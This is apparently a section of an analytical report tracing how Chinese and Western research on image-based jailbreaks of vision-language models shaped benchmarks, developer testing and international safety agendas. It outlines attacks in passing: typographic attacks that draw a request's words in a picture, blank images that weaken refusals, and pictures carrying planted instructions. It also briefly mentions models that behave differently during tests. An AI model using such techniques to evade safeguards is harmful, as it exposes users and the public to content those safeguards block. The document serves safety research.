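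HarmBench may have underestimated typographic attacks, which draw the words of a request in a picture and which Chinese researchers understood better. Mazeika and colleagues found that their version had a low success rate. Three months earlier, Gong and colleagues had shown that drawing the original question, without the careful wording of their own attack, never worked on LLaVA. If HarmBench used plain drawn requests, its low rate does not show that typographic attacks are weak.

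Chinese groups also examined HarmBench. In VLSBench, Hu and colleagues found that nearly every image request their judge labelled harmful was also harmful as text alone. This was a useful correction to the benchmark, but it came after Western researchers had decided to test images.

Other teams did use Chinese-affiliated research on images:

| Work | Use of Chinese-affiliated image research |
|---|---|
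| OpenAI, September 2023 | None cited on image jailbreaks |
| Mazeika and colleagues, February 2024 | None cited on image attacks |
| Zong and colleagues (Edinburgh and EPFL), February 2024 | Tested their defence against Gong's attack |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2024 version | Took their threat model from Zhao and discussed the Bard study |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (California), 2024 | Used examples from Gong's set in training |

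Bailey and colleagues adopted the threat model from Zhao's study, which is a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. They explain that Zhao and Dong changed what a model perceived in a picture, while they wanted the picture to carry instructions. The Chinese-affiliated work also gave them an earlier method to compare with.

HarmBench and the Edinburgh study appeared in the same month, but only the Edinburgh study used Gong's attack. Western researchers had evidently begun to use Chinese work by early 2024, though not every paper on the subject cited it yet.

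*Walking the Embedding Space*, an October 2026 paper, divides credit in a similar way. Its attack extracts documents from systems that search a private collection before answering, and it also delivers its instructions through a picture. The paper credits Greshake for the idea of planted instructions, and Bagdasaryan, Bailey, Qi and Shayegani for showing what images can do. But it describes work by Gong and colleagues, apparently their typographic attack, as closest to its own mechanism. Researchers may therefore remember Western groups for starting work on the problem and a Chinese group for a particular method that still works.

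Reuse of *MM-SafetyBench* looks more regional. At least seven later studies with authors in mainland China, Hong Kong or Singapore used it, including ECSO, *SPA-VL* and the January 2026 report on leading models. Its influence abroad may therefore be smaller than its number of uses suggests. The regional divide is less clear-cut because the original paper had a British co-author and some later papers had Western researchers.

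### Images in international reports

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Two of the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group.

The report's list of key developments since January 2025 includes biological misuse, cyberattacks and models that behave differently during tests, but not attacks through images. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues mention sexual images made without the subject's consent, so harmful output from image generators is among the risks they highlight. The list and summary show what the writers considered most urgent, but not which research influenced the more detailed chapters on safeguards.

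Chinese institutions had a larger part in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a July document that came out of a meeting in May. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI shared the lead writing with Casper and Mindermann. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and a fifth is from Concordia AI. Contributors also came from RealAI and Fudan University, which have both published on image safety.

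The executive summary lists "nudification and other sexual abuse material" among the fastest-growing misuse incidents, but doesn't mention using pictures to jailbreak a chatbot. A separate list of priorities by policy area includes child safety and image-based abuse, with a need for methods that remove the ability to produce such material from published models and still work after later retraining. The list also includes defences against hidden instructions that hijack agents, a danger Bagdasaryan and Bailey had demonstrated with images.

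The international agenda therefore includes images, but the summary emphasizes abusive image generation more than vision-language models, where Chinese groups started earliest.

Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing image-based abuse as "comparatively mature". They think progress depends on standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. "Mature" may be fair for filtering abuse material from training data, but it seems optimistic for concept erasure, since researchers have repeatedly restored erased concepts.

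Chinese participation in these documents shows that researchers from China can help set international priorities, though their image-safety papers may not have earned them that role. Most of the institutions involved also work on language models, agents or policy, and several participants are senior figures known for other work.

### What developers would have done anyway

OpenAI's system card is good evidence that laboratories would have tested images even without Chinese research. A company that sells a model that reads pictures has an obvious reason to check whether users can submit a banned request as a picture. OpenAI also had experience with image safety from its DALL·E models and reused some of those safeguards.

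OpenAI reported a 100% refusal rate on its screenshots, but typographic attacks by Gong and colleagues later succeeded against GPT-4V up to 70% of the time. Gong's team allowed five attempts at each question and used different wording, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's figure. They do show that the model still had a considerable weakness despite its perfect score on an internal test.

In tests by Li and colleagues, a blank picture weakened the refusals of Google's Gemini Pro Vision but not those of OpenAI's GPT-4V. Commercial pressure had apparently led OpenAI, but not yet Google, to deal with this problem. Many makers of open models were academic groups with no product to protect, so they had even less reason to test.

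It is therefore easier to argue that image testing would have happened anyway than that it would have been done as well. Someone at a large laboratory would have tried screenshots, but it is much less certain that companies would have published how often the attacks worked, compared competing models, or given outsiders the questions needed to repeat the test.

Those who credit Chinese groups emphasise the groups' public work. OpenAI explains in its card how it built its multimodal training examples, but the card doesn't include the dataset. Gong and colleagues supplied questions that others could use, as did the *MM-SafetyBench* team, and *SPA-VL* later provided about 100,000 samples for preference training. A small university group can't easily create that much data, and it has no access to a company's internal tests.

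Size alone doesn't prove that the larger Chinese datasets made more difference to safety. VLGuard, from Edinburgh and EPFL, had only about 3,000 instructions, yet training on it almost eliminated several simple attacks on LLaVA. The larger datasets may, however, cover more kinds of harm and allow other training methods.

Chinese groups have published many papers, but their estimated share of image-safety research is well short of half, so the number of papers does not establish that they supplied most of the measurements. They have a strong claim on particular problems, for which they published some of the earliest careful comparisons and test sets that later researchers continued to use. These problems include words in pictures and pictures that weaken a model's safeguards when the request is otherwise unchanged.

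Changes in developers' behaviour are harder to attribute. Leading models now resist many of the 2023 attacks, and Meta has built a version of its Llama Guard classifier that reads images. Developers may have responded to Chinese papers, Western ones, their own tests or all three. It would be better evidence if a developer said that it had used a particular test set, found a failure and changed its training as a result. OpenAI gave that kind of account of its internal tests in its 2023 card, but it did not credit any Chinese image research with prompting the changes.
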